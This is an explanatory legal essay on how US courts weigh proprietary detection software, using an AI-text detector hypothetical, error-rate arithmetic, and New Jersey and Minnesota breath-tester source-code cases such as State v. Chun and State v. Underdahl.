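# How Courts Should Treat Proprietary AI-Based Detection Evidence

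## How detection software becomes evidence, and the rules that test it

Detection software tests for the presence of something, such as alcohol in a driver's breath, a suspect's DNA in a mixture, a known face in a crowd, or signs of AI use in a text or video. Its result, called a detection output, can serve as evidence in court even though nobody there can confirm it by looking. Much of this software is proprietary, meaning the company or agency behind it keeps the code, the model or the data from the public. The party offering the output (the proponent) wants the court to rely on it, while the party it harms (the opponent) wants to know how the software produced it. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence govern such disputes, and many states have modelled their own rules on them.

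In a hypothetical case, a freelance writer sues a magazine for an unpaid fee. The contract barred machine-written work, and the magazine defends itself with a one-page report from an online detector that labels the work "AI-generated, 97%". The writer insists that she wrote every word and asks how the detector reached that figure. The magazine does not know, and the company that makes the detector says its method is a trade secret.

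### From input to witness

The page in the court file is the result of several steps, and an error can enter at any of them. The first step is giving the software an input. Here an editor pasted in the article, perhaps in a version that a colleague had already run through a grammar tool. In a criminal case, an officer might take a breath sample or a technician might swab the handle of a gun. If the input is spoiled or mislabelled, the result will be wrong even if the software is flawless.

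The software then processes the input. In a breath tester, the firmware (the software built into the device) converts a sensor's signal into an alcohol concentration. A text detector turns words into numbers and runs them through a trained model, which calculates a score using weights, the numbers it learned from examples. The formula may be wrong, the programmers may have coded a correct formula badly, or the training examples may have little in common with the item at issue.

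A score becomes a finding only when it crosses a threshold that someone at the company chose. A lower threshold flags more machine-written text, but it also wrongly flags more human writing. The choice of threshold seldom appears on the printout, which may also leave the score undefined. A figure of "97%" could be the model's raw score, an estimate of how much of the article a machine wrote, or the accuracy rate from the company's advertising. The witness who presents the result may be an engineer or just the editor who pasted the text into the software.

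A wrong output can result from a fault of method, code, calibration or use, and different records reveal each kind. A detector that treats predictable wording as a sign that a machine wrote the text will misjudge people who write predictably, even if the programmers made no mistakes. A validation study, which tests the detector on samples whose true answers are known, can reveal this fault of method. A fault in the code makes the program depart from its design, for instance by dropping a reading that it should average. A reviewer can find such a fault in the source code (the human-readable instructions from which programmers build the program), but a validation study may miss it if it appears only under rare conditions. Calibration sets how the internal signal is converted into the reported figure. If a technician adjusts a breath tester against a reference sample of the wrong strength, the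 device will misread every driver, and only the maintenance records will show why. Faults of use are operator errors, such as skipping a waiting period or applying the tool to material it was never meant for.

Judge Jesse Furman (2026) listed similar problems with AI in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, written on behalf of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules. His list includes "function creep" (use for unintended purposes), analytical error, bias in the underlying data or formulas, and processes that nobody can interpret.

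### Admissibility and weight

A judge decides whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much to believe it (its weight). This division matters a good deal for software, because jurors may overlook a doubt that the judge leaves to them. Andrea Roth, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, warns that algorithmic tools can look more reliable than they are, because they seem objective and their secrecy hides the sources of error from the people weighing the result.

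The older American test for scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a lie-detector result because the method lacked "general acceptance" among scientists. Under *Frye*, a judge can largely rely on how widely scientists in the relevant field accept a method. New York and several other states still use the test. It works poorly when only a program's sellers have examined it, because few independent scientists can then judge whether the program is reliable.

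Federal courts moved on in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects that the plaintiffs blamed on an anti-nausea drug. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the sole test and that the trial judge must find the expert's method reliable. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, complained that the majority was making judges into "amateur scientists". The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual written for federal judges, gives the five factors that the Court offered as a flexible guide:

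1. whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it;
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards and controls exist for its operation, and whether anyone maintains them;
5. how far the relevant scientists accept it.

The magazine's report would meet some of the criteria more easily than others. A customer may be able to test the detector without access to its trade secrets, by running texts of known origin through it, if the licence allows. Peer review is harder. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) notes that trade secrecy may restrict it, and that courts often do not know how representative a vendor's test data were. For the error rate, the court has only what the company has measured and chosen to publish.

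A vendor's word alone may not be enough to get detection evidence admitted. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court excluded the plaintiffs' expert testimony because they had presented "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". Experts who had done their research for the lawsuit had to point to an objective source other than their own word. The Supreme Court later allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony to technical and experience-based experts, so it also covers software engineers.

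Rule 702 now contains these holdings. The current rule, in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, allows a qualified expert to testify if the proponent shows the court that four things are more likely than not true: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

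The words "more likely than not" date from a 2023 amendment. Many federal judges had been treating thin data and doubtful application of a method as questions of the evidence's weight, not its admissibility. Some took encouragement from a remark in *Daubert* that cross-examination is the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", but that remark applies only to evidence the judge has already found admissible. The amendment was also meant to keep experts from overstating their conclusions. The National Academies give the example of *United States v. Machado-Erazo* (2018), in which an expert gave the precise location of a phone although the technology could place it only within a general area. A witness who presented a detector's raw score as a 97 percent chance that a machine wrote the article would make much the same mistake.

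Rule 702 has limits that favour the proponent. A judge need not make findings unless the opponent objects, and may not exclude an opinion merely because it seems wrong. Once the judge finds the requirements satisfied, any remaining criticism goes to the opinion's weight. The rule also refers to a witness who testifies as an expert, but a printout can reach the jury without one. Furman gives the example of a facial-recognition result introduced through a person who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to such evidence. A draft Rule 707, still under study in May 2026, would settle the question for AI.

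### Authentication and its limits

The proponent must also authenticate every exhibit by showing that it is what the proponent says it is. The standard is low because Rule 901(a) requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding". The judge need not be persuaded, as long as a reasonable jury could be. One of the rule's examples, 901(b)(9), covers output from a process or system and calls for evidence that the process "produces an accurate result".

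Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a proponent authenticate a machine-generated record with a written certificate instead of live testimony. A qualified person certifies that an electronic system made the record and produces accurate results, and the proponent gives the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. The rule was meant to avoid the expense of calling witnesses. The *Judicature* article *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016) describes a court-martial in which the judge required a witness to travel from San Francisco to Maryland to authenticate an archived web page. Its model example of the new procedure is a log in which Windows automatically records that someone plugged a USB drive into a computer.

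For a log of that sort, "accurate" means that the system faithfully recorded an event. A detector's certificate can be accurate in the same sense without resolving the dispute. Suppose an employee of the detector company certifies that on 3 March the service received this article and returned "AI-generated, 97%". The report is then authentic because the program did produce it, but the program may still be wrong about who wrote the article, just as a complete log from a broken thermometer faithfully records the wrong temperatures. The committee's note to Rule 902(13), which Furman quotes, therefore provides that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes the problem of machine learning as "one of reliability, not authenticity".

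The wording of the rules still invites confusion, because 901(b)(9) puts a question about accuracy inside a rule about identity. Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, has called for its repeal on that ground. The *Texas Law Review* essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines what repeal would affect, using federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. It found only nineteen that discussed authentication under the provision, and the proponent had relied on it in just two. Several of the courts treated accuracy and identity as one question. One drew on an earlier appellate statement that a party must establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy" merely to authenticate an image from it. Another rejected tracking data from a UPS truck because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. Nineteen written opinions are a small sample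 that omits routine rulings from the bench. Still, an opponent who contests only authenticity risks arguing over the easier standard to meet, and should also object under Rule 702.

### Getting to see inside

Reliability is hard to challenge without information about the software. In a civil suit like the writer's, each side may demand relevant material in proportion to the needs of the case, and may subpoena a company that is not a party. A criminal defendant has narrower tools. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 entitles the defence to test reports, a statement of what the prosecution's experts will say and why, and documents and data that are material to preparing a defence. However, the rule covers such documents and data only if they are in the government's "possession, custody, or control". If a vendor licenses its program to a police laboratory but keeps the source code, prosecutors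 can answer that they have nothing to hand over. The defence must then subpoena the vendor and, under *United States v. Nixon* (1974), show relevance, admissibility and specificity, though it is difficult to be specific about a flaw in code the defence has never seen.

The Constitution also requires prosecutors to disclose some evidence even if the defence does not request it. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), they must disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. Later cases extended this duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness, and to evidence known to the police working on the case. Records of failed calibrations in a state laboratory are a strong candidate for disclosure. The case for disclosing unexamined source code is weaker, because nobody can yet say that it favours the defence, and a private vendor may not count as part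 of the prosecution team.

Defendants also invoke due process, the broader guarantee of a fair hearing, arguing that they cannot answer a result whose basis is secret. Courts have been cautious with this argument. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a score from a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, but it attached warnings about the program's secrecy and ruled that the score could not be the sole basis for a decision.

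The Sixth Amendment gives the accused a right to confront "the witnesses against him". In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) the Supreme Court applied this right to forensic reports, holding that an analyst's sworn certificate that a substance is cocaine is testimony, so the defence may insist on cross-examining the analyst. Many courts do not extend the right to a machine's output. They reason that the right covers statements, that only a person can make a statement, and that an instrument's reading is therefore data. As the Seventh Circuit put it in *United States v. Moon* (2008), "Nor is a machine a 'witness against' anyone." Under the same definition of a statement, machine output also falls outside the rule against hearsay.

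The *Judicature* article illustrates the distinction between machine output and human statements with a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample. The instrument's own report of a positive result for heroin can be admitted with a certificate, but the chemist's affidavit that, in his opinion, the sample contained heroin cannot be admitted unless he appears. *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) tightened the rule for human statements by barring a substitute expert from passing on an absent analyst's testimonial statements as the basis for an opinion. According to Furman, lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without mentioning it, and most appear to think not.

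The argument that a machine's output is data rather than a person's statement is weaker for detection software than for a simple instrument. People chose the software's threshold, training data and wording of the result, so the output reflects their judgments even though they don't testify. But as long as courts treat the output as data, the defendant has no right under the Confrontation Clause to question the programmer, and must rely on access to the system through discovery to test the evidence instead.

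At this point the vendor invokes trade secrecy. No federal evidence rule creates a privilege for trade secrets. Congress did not enact the one that drafters proposed in the 1970s, and Rule 501 leaves privileges to the common law, or to state law where state law governs a civil claim. Some states have codified the privilege. California's version lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it if doing so "will not tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The privilege is conditional, unlike the near-absolute protection for communications between lawyer and client. In civil cases, the owner usually must show that the material is secret and that disclosure would do harm, the other side must show that it needs the material, and the judge weighs the harm against the need.

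Courts often resolve disputes over secret source code with a protective order, which lets a party see secret material and limits what the party may do with it. A typical order might let one named expert examine the code in a room with an offline computer, forbid copying, and keep the expert's report under seal. Such an order addresses most of the vendor's concern that the code will reach a competitor. The harder disputes are over the order's terms, because an expert who may read the code but not run it, or who may take only handwritten notes, can check much less than the order seems to allow.

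### What an error rate is

*Daubert* refers to a "rate of error" as if there were one. A detector has at least two, and they fall on different people. Suppose that someone independent tests the magazine's detector on 1,000 articles of known origin, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as AI-generated | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written by a machine | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Written by a person | 24 | 776 | 800 |
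| Total | 204 | 796 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, here 24 of the 800 human articles, or 3 percent. This is the figure the writer cares about. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the system misses, here 20 of 200, or 10 percent. The base rate is the share of all tested items that are actual positives, here 200 of 1,000, or 20 percent. It depends on the articles tested, not the detector, so a magazine's real submissions may have a very different base rate.

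A likelihood ratio combines the two error rates into a measure of how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The detector flags 90 percent of machine-written articles and 3 percent of human ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 3, or 30. The odds that a machine wrote this article also depend on the base rate, so they are not necessarily 30 to 1.

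DNA software reports its results in this form. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), which the National Academies describe, the program STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million to 1 for the defendant's DNA on a gun. The court separately considered the rate at which the program correctly excluded people who had not contributed to a sample, which was 99.1 percent. The ratio expresses the strength of one result under the program's own assumptions, while the exclusion rate comes from checking the program against known answers. The exclusion rate does not measure how often the program misses a real contributor.

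Vendors tend to advertise a single "accuracy", the share of all items that the system classified correctly. In the table, the detector classified 180 machine-written and 776 human articles correctly out of 1,000, for an accuracy of 95.6 percent. A second detector could catch all 200 machine-written articles, wrongly flag 44 human ones, and have the same accuracy. A third could flag no human articles, miss 44 machine-written ones, and also score 95.6 percent. The false positive rates of the three are 3 percent, 5.5 percent and zero, and nobody could work them out from the accuracy alone.

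Accuracy also depends on the mix of test items. If only 30 of the 1,000 articles were machine-written, a program that labeled every article human-written would be 97 percent accurate without detecting anything. The writer would need the company to disclose the four counts in the table, the threshold and software version used to produce them, any items it left out as inconclusive, and whether the human-written articles in the test resembled hers.

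## Breath tests in New Jersey: what a review of the source code found

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics, after experts for both sides had read its source code. Police in seventeen of the state's twenty-one counties used the device on drivers they had arrested. A New Jersey driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 percent is guilty without further proof of drunkenness, and a first offender at 0.10 percent or above loses their licence for longer. A small error near either figure can therefore change the verdict or the penalty.

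### How the Alcotest 7110 reaches its figure

Justice Hoens (2008), in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, explained that the device measures the alcohol in each breath twice. The breath enters a chamber where any alcohol absorbs infrared light, and the firmware calculates the concentration from the amount of light absorbed. It produces a new reading every quarter of a second while the driver blows. A small part of the same breath then goes to a fuel cell, where a catalyst oxidises the alcohol, which generates an electric current. The current rises and falls over time, and the area under its curve gives the second measurement.

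Both measurements are of breath, but the statute sets its limits for alcohol in the blood. The firmware converts one to the other by assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The real ratio varies from person to person. The court accepted 2,100 because it understates blood alcohol for most people, although it overstates it for a small number.

The operator must first watch the driver for twenty minutes, so that alcohol left in the mouth does not inflate the result. The device then tests a vapour of known strength, 0.10 percent, and stops if the reading falls outside 0.095 to 0.105. The driver blows twice, at least two minutes apart, which yields four readings. If the readings agree closely enough, the firmware takes the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so that 0.089 becomes 0.08. Otherwise, the driver gives a third breath. The device prints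 every reading and the final figure on an Alcohol Influence Report.

### How the defence got the code

Twenty drivers charged in Middlesex County challenged their breath test results. In December 2005 the New Jersey Supreme Court took over the case and put first offenders' sentences on hold. It appointed a retired appellate judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the evidence and report his findings. By April 2007 the dispute was delaying at least 10,000 cases, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Court Ruling Could Affect 10,000 Drunk Driving Cases* (2007).

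King's first report, reprinted in *Judge releases findings regarding Alcotest DWI machine* (2007), describes two orders he made in February 2006. One required the State to give the defence information about the firmware, algorithms and source code, under a protective order if necessary. The other required it to lend three machines to defence counsel and one to the state bar association. Draeger treated the code as proprietary, refused to disclose it on any terms, and declined King's invitation to join the case. King concluded that he could count this refusal against the device, but he proceeded without the code. After four months of hearings, he found the Alcotest generally reliable, subject to a number of changes.

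He had to rely on black-box testing, which means giving a device samples of known strength and checking its readings. Hoens saw "considerable force" in the argument that if a machine keeps measuring known samples correctly, how it does so matters little. The court still wanted the defence to have a chance to read the code, given the constitutional rights at stake. It could now arrange this because Draeger had reversed its position and joined the case in March 2007. The court first planned to have a single independent software firm, acceptable to both Draeger and the defendants, review the code. They could not agree on one, and King did not feel equipped to choose, so the court let each side hire its own reviewer at its own expense.

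Draeger hired SysTest to review the source code, and the defendants hired Base One Technologies. The defence lawyers' *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code* is a partisan account of both reviews. According to the summary, SysTest found complicated code that had grown through many versions, but no evidence that anyone had meant to falsify results. The lawyers objected that SysTest had looked only for malicious code and had not checked whether the program worked. Base One reported 19,400 potential errors and concluded that the software would fail American industry standards for software development.

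Neither conclusion answered the court's question. Honest programmers can write faulty code, and a count of potential errors does not show how many could alter a driver's result. More useful information came from ten further days of testimony, in which experts and Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, discussed particular parts of the program.

### What the examination found

The only fault in the code that could produce a wrong figure was a buffer overflow, which occurs when a program tries to store more data than it has set aside memory for. The firmware had room for four readings, but a driver who gives three breaths produces six. The extra data corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest of the six, the device reported the next lowest instead, so the error could only hurt the driver. Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found the fault, and Shaffer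 admitted introducing it. Because the report still printed all six readings correctly, the court ordered the State to recalculate the affected results instead of discarding them.

Black-box testing was unlikely to catch this fault, because it appeared only after the results from two breaths disagreed. Such testing uses repeated samples of a known solution, which should give results that agree.

However, few drivers gave a third breath, largely because of a change the State made. In *State v. Foley* (2003), a trial judge misstated how closely the readings had to agree, giving a range twice as wide as the real one. Thomas Brettell, the director of the state's forensic laboratory, knew this was mathematically wrong. The State still had Draeger reprogram the device to use the wider range, partly in response to complaints about how often it required a third breath. Perhaps one driver in twenty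 had needed a third breath under the old setting, but almost none did after the change, which came in firmware version 3.11.

In an example from Hoens, a driver's four readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, with an average of 0.086. Version 3.11 allowed readings within 0.01 of the average, so it would have accepted all four and reported 0.08, enough to convict. The court required readings to be within 0.005 of the average, between 0.081 and 0.091, which excludes the reading of 0.080. This driver should have given a third breath, which might have led to an acquittal. The court refused to admit such results, a harsher remedy than the one it chose for the buffer overflow.

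But the State had asked for the wide tolerance, so it was not a bug in the program. King had identified it in his first report, before anyone outside Draeger had seen the code. By then he had also found that many older women could not provide the minimum breath of 1.5 litres and so risked being charged with refusing the test. In a German study in the record, women over eighty averaged 1.2 litres. Some of the most important findings in *Chun* therefore came from test data, the device's settings and the testimony of the people who chose those settings.

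The fuel-cell correction also came out through testimony, when Shaffer disclosed it near the end of his evidence. Neither software firm had noticed it. An ageing fuel cell reacts more slowly, so the device stops measuring before the cell has finished and records too little alcohol. If the test on the known vapour shows this drift, the firmware raises the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading.

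The defendants argued that Draeger had marketed the device as making two independent measurements, and that the code might hide other adjustments. Hoens agreed that the correction undercut the marketing. The court still accepted the correction because it only partly made up for alcohol that the old cell had missed. The records also contained many tests in which the fuel-cell reading was higher than the other reading, which would not happen if the firmware were always raising it to match.

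Even a small correction can decide a case near the legal limit. If the infrared reading is 0.083 and the uncorrected fuel-cell reading is 0.079, the firmware can add 0.001 to the fuel-cell reading, which changes the reported result from 0.07 to 0.08. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the 0.079 was too low, and the scientific evidence on that point favoured the State. The defendants had a better argument about independence, because a correction that moves one reading towards the other makes their agreement a less informative check.

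They also attacked how the firmware combined successive infrared readings. It averaged the first two, averaged that result with the third, and so on, which gave the last reading half the total weight. For readings of 0.060, 0.070, 0.080 and 0.080, this method gives about 0.076, while an ordinary average gives 0.0725. A defence account quoted in Splice Today's *You Broke It!* (2009) wrongly claimed that the method favoured the first reading. The court approved of the extra weight on later readings because the last air out comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood. The device also accepts a breath only once the infrared readings have levelled off, which limits how much the choice of average can affect the result.

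Version 3.11 also disabled a feature that shut the device down after a catastrophic error. A defence expert suggested that without this feature the machine might print a false result, but he could not explain how. The other experts expected the machine to get stuck in an endless loop and print nothing. The court ordered the State to have the feature restored, but let earlier results stand.

The defence expert's remaining criticisms were that the code was outdated, followed no recognisable design standard, and relied too much on global variables (values that any part of a program can change). The court saw these as matters of style or theory and declined to impose a programming standard. Hoens wrote that the record "leaves us confident that its errors have been revealed". This seems too strong, because two firms had read the code and missed the fuel-cell correction. Although the correction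 was a deliberate feature rather than an error, reviewers who missed it could also have missed errors.

### Recalculating a three-breath test

To correct for the buffer overflow, the court adapted a formula that Shaffer had devised and attached it to its order as a worksheet. The following readings are invented, but a driver could have produced them under version 3.11:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
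|---|---:|---:|
| First | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Second | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.084 | 0.082 |

The first two breaths are too far apart even for the doubled tolerance, so the device prompts for a third. The worksheet compares the third breath with each of the others. For each pair, it averages the four readings and sets limits above and below that average by 5 percent or 0.005, whichever is greater.

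The first and third breaths average 0.095. Five percent of that is 0.00475, so the margin is 0.005 and the permitted range is 0.090 to 0.100. All four readings fall outside it, so the pair fails. The second and third breaths average 0.082, with a permitted range of 0.077 to 0.087. All four readings fall inside it, so this pair is valid.

The correct result is the lowest reading in the valid pair, 0.079, which becomes 0.07 when the third decimal place is dropped. That is below the limit. The lowest reading is also the one that the buffer overflow corrupts, so on Shaffer's account the device would have moved on to the next lowest, 0.082, and reported 0.08. (If both pairs had been valid, the worksheet would have taken the lowest of all six readings. If neither had been, the report would have been inadmissible.)

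The lowest number on the report can also be wrong, although using it would be simpler. Hoens gave the example of a driver whose first breath reads 0.030 and 0.031, second 0.085 and 0.088, and third 0.091 and 0.092. Only the second and third breaths agree, so the correct figure is 0.08, far above the lowest reading.

### The court's conditions

All six participating justices found the Alcotest reliable enough for its results to be admissible, under the general-acceptance test that New Jersey then used. They attached these conditions:

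- Draeger would reprogram the device with the narrower tolerance, fix the buffer overflow and restore the detection of catastrophic errors. It would also lower the minimum breath to 1.2 litres for women over sixty.
- For tests taken on the old firmware, the State would recalculate each result it wanted to use and put the calculation in the court record.
- The State would inspect and recalibrate every device twice a year instead of once.
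- Only Draeger would be able to alter the firmware, and every printed report would identify the version in use.
- The State would notify the public and the state bar association of any proposed change, in enough detail to show what the change was.
- Draeger would offer defence lawyers and their experts training like that given to police operators, at a reasonable cost.
- The State would produce twelve foundational documents in discovery, including calibration records and certificates for the test solutions, and would build a central database of test results that defendants could consult.

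The court required only a few of the twelve documents to be put into evidence at trial, and regarded most of the others as "tests of tests". It also turned down a request to appoint an independent firm to review future versions of the code, leaving the question until someone challenged a new version.

These conditions partly made up for a right the court had withheld. Hoens conceded that a printed result sufficient to convict might look like "the modern day, functional equivalent of testimony", but the court held that the report fell outside the Confrontation Clause. Defendants could instead question the operator and inspect the records. The operator, who has no dials to turn and cannot affect the software, would have little to say about the code.

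In 2013 the defendants returned to court, complaining that the State had neither revised the software nor built a proper database, as ordered. The State asked permission to keep using version 3.11, arguing that the revised version 3.13 would make the database unusable, according to Midpage's case summary, *State v. Chun* (2013). The court rejected the defendants' challenge that September, finding the test reliable and the database adequate, Claims Journal (2013) reported.

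The next serious problem was with calibration, not the code. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered Alcotests calibrated without an accurate check of the test solution's temperature. A special master had found that skipping this check, which required a thermometer traceable to the national standard, undermined the reliability of later results.

### The Alcotest 9510 and the cost of experts

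Draeger stopped making the 7110, spare parts ran out, and New Jersey began to replace it with the Alcotest 9510. Massachusetts courts had already dealt with that model, but *Chun* did not cover it, and Hoens had expressly declined to comment on other models or their software. In January 2023, with nine drivers contesting 9510 results in municipal courts, the State asked the Supreme Court to settle the dispute for all drivers.

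The New Jersey Supreme Court took one of the nine cases, that of Colleen Cunningham, and appointed Judge Richard Geiger to hold hearings. Its order of 1 May, *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2023), also imposed a partial stay, which paused prosecutions that depended entirely on a 9510 result. Others could proceed on different evidence, such as an officer's observations, if prosecutors left out the breath result. That August the New Jersey State Bar Association noted in its *Letter Brief re Motion to Halt Further Use of Alcotest 9510* (2023) that *Chun* had taken more than two years, and warned that a similar delay could infringe the right to a speedy trial.

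A dispute over who would pay Cunningham's experts took up most of the next two years. *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (Blee, 2025) gives the court's own chronology. Cunningham asked the State to pay in July 2023. She argued that it was the State that wanted a statewide ruling and that she was the named party "by mere happenstance", so she should not have to fund the defence side of the case alone, even if she was not poor. She relied on *Cassidy*, where the court had made the State pay for an indigent defendant's experts.

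Geiger agreed with Cunningham in August 2023. The State appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that *Cassidy* was different because it involved an indigent defendant and alleged police wrongdoing. The State also argued that paying would create a conflict of interest, because it would have to oversee its opponent's choice of experts, and that Cunningham would have needed experts to challenge the device anyway. In October 2023 the Supreme Court overturned Geiger's order and left Cunningham free to apply to the public defender's office, which found her ineligible. She tried again in 2024. In July 2025 the court made the State pay for daily transcripts but again refused to make it pay for experts, and in August it declined to reconsider.

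Cunningham then withdrew her challenge. The lawyers proposed ways to keep the case going, including court-paid experts and a hearing with no named defendant, but the court considered none viable. None of the other eight drivers had asked to take her place. The court dismissed the case and lifted the stay on 19 December 2025, without ruling on whether the 9510 was reliable. The case lasted nearly thirty-two months, longer than *Chun* spent before the same court.

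The State's conflict-of-interest argument has some merit, but it is a stronger argument against letting prosecutors control the money than against public funding. A judge or an independent office could approve the experts' fees. Without such an arrangement, one driver had to pay for evidence that would have benefited every driver tested on the device, so it is not surprising that nobody volunteered to take over from Cunningham. The twenty defendants in *Chun* could at least share the cost.

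Meanwhile, the 9510 had known firmware faults. In June 2024 the state's director of criminal justice, J. Stephen Ferketic, instructed police to disregard the final figure on the display (*Interim Guidance on DWI Prosecutions with Alcotest 9510 Instruments Pending Firmware Updates*, 2024). That figure was an average of the readings, but New Jersey prosecutes on the lowest, so the displayed figure could be too high. Operators also had to use a separate calculator to confirm that the readings agreed.

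Those instructions were still in force a year later, when Ferketic's successor, Theresa Hilton, added another in *Interim Guidance on Refusal Prosecutions with Alcotest 9510 Instruments* (2025). The device still required 1.5 litres of breath from women aged sixty and over, seventeen years after *Chun* had set their minimum at 1.2. Until Draeger's update arrived, police were not to charge these women with refusal if they had blown at least 1.2 litres and the device had rejected repeated attempts as too small. The State could identify both problems from the device's visible behaviour, without a court-ordered review of the code. *Cunningham* was supposed to determine whether the code contains less visible faults.

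Prosecutors may now use 9510 results again, and defendants may challenge them case by case. The lawyer Kenneth Vercammen (2026), in *Attorney General memo to Prosecutions for DWI Alcotest 9510 machines*, reprinted the State's guidance after the dismissal. Under the guidance, prosecutors should rely on *Chun* as before, report any new challenge so that the State can again seek one statewide hearing, and tell defendants that the defence pays for its own experts. Another driver who challenges the device could therefore end up in the same position as Cunningham.

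*Chun* is a weaker precedent here than the guidance suggests, because it concerned different software and because New Jersey replaced the general-acceptance test in criminal cases in 2023 with an approach modelled on *Daubert*. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* reports that the state's Supreme Court has since ordered a full hearing on fingerprint evidence. The court held that a century of acceptance by judges did not excuse a trial court from examining the evidence's reliability. By that reasoning, the long acceptance of breath testing would not settle whether this device works.

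For now, defendants mostly receive paperwork. In a February 2026 memo, which Vercammen reprinted in *NJ Attorney General Memo to Prosecutors on Documents to always be provided in Discovery*, Hilton listed fifteen foundational documents that prosecutors must hand over in every 9510 case. The public database for the new device was not ready, so defendants had to request data through the prosecutor, free of charge. Hilton also cited a limit that an appeals court set in *State v. Robertson* (2014). If Draeger runs tests while repairing a device and keeps the results, the State need not produce them, and the defendant has to subpoena the company.

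## Breath tests in Minnesota and Massachusetts: access to code and withheld laboratory records

In *Chun*, New Jersey's highest court arranged for both sides to read the breath tester's code. In Minnesota, drivers had to apply for access one at a time. The state used the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, an infrared breath tester made by CMI of Kentucky. The Minnesota Supreme Court considered two drivers' cases together in *State v. Underdahl* (2009), and only one driver won access.

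### What the two drivers filed

Police arrested Dale Underdahl in February 2006 and Timothy Brunner in July 2007. Their breath tests read 0.23 and 0.18. Each man asked for the testing machine's complete source code, and each trial judge gave the State thirty days to produce it or lose the breath test as evidence. In *State v. Underdahl* (2008), the Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed both orders because neither man had shown that the code might bear on his guilt.

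The State also argued that it did not possess the code, because CMI owned it. This argument failed because the terms of Minnesota's 1996 request for bids on a new breath tester made any copyrightable material the State's property. The Supreme Court accepted that the State had possession or control of the code. A government that buys detection software can therefore settle this question in the contract.

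The remaining issue was relevance. Minnesota's rule lets a judge order disclosure if the defendant shows that the material "may relate to the guilt or innocence of the defendant". Underdahl submitted no exhibits with his motion and argued that the only way to dispute a breath test was to attack the testing method. Brunner submitted nine exhibits, including testimony by David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on how examining the source code of voting machines exposes their defects. Others recorded Brunner's attempts to get the code from the State and from CMI, and the last was the defence's report on the New Jersey code. The Supreme Court reinstated the order in Brunner's case but not in Underdahl's, because Underdahl had offered no theory of how the code could help him.

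This test seems circular, because a defendant must explain what might be wrong with the code before he is allowed to see it. Brunner met the test without identifying any fault in the Intoxilyzer, by showing that reviewers had reported defects in comparable software once they could read it. But his best exhibit existed only because a court in another state had already given the defence access to a breath tester's code. The first person to challenge a new kind of detector may have no such report.

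Justice Page, dissenting in part, thought Underdahl had shown enough to get the code, because his guilt depended on his alcohol concentration and the code determined how the Intoxilyzer calculated it. Page also found it odd that Underdahl was denied the code when his liberty was at stake, since another judge had already granted it to him in the civil case over his driving licence. Page's reasoning would let every driver charged on the strength of a breath test see the code. The majority's rule mostly required later defendants to file more documents, since they could copy Brunner's exhibits.

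Appeals over the next few months suggest that the required showing was small. The Minnesota Court of Appeals accepted an expert's affidavit together with a letter about two inconsistent data reports from a single test. K&L Gates' *State v. Hall* (2009), a law firm's digest, reports that the court refused a driver who offered only a "bare assertion" that he needed the code. Two weeks later, the court found a "minimally sufficient showing" in the argument that the code could reveal inaccuracy, according to K&L Gates' *Freeman v. Comm'r of Public Safety* (2009). The two arguments sound much alike, but *Freeman* was a civil case against the state's Commissioner of Public Safety, and the looser discovery rules in civil cases may explain the different outcomes.

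### One hearing for thousands of drivers

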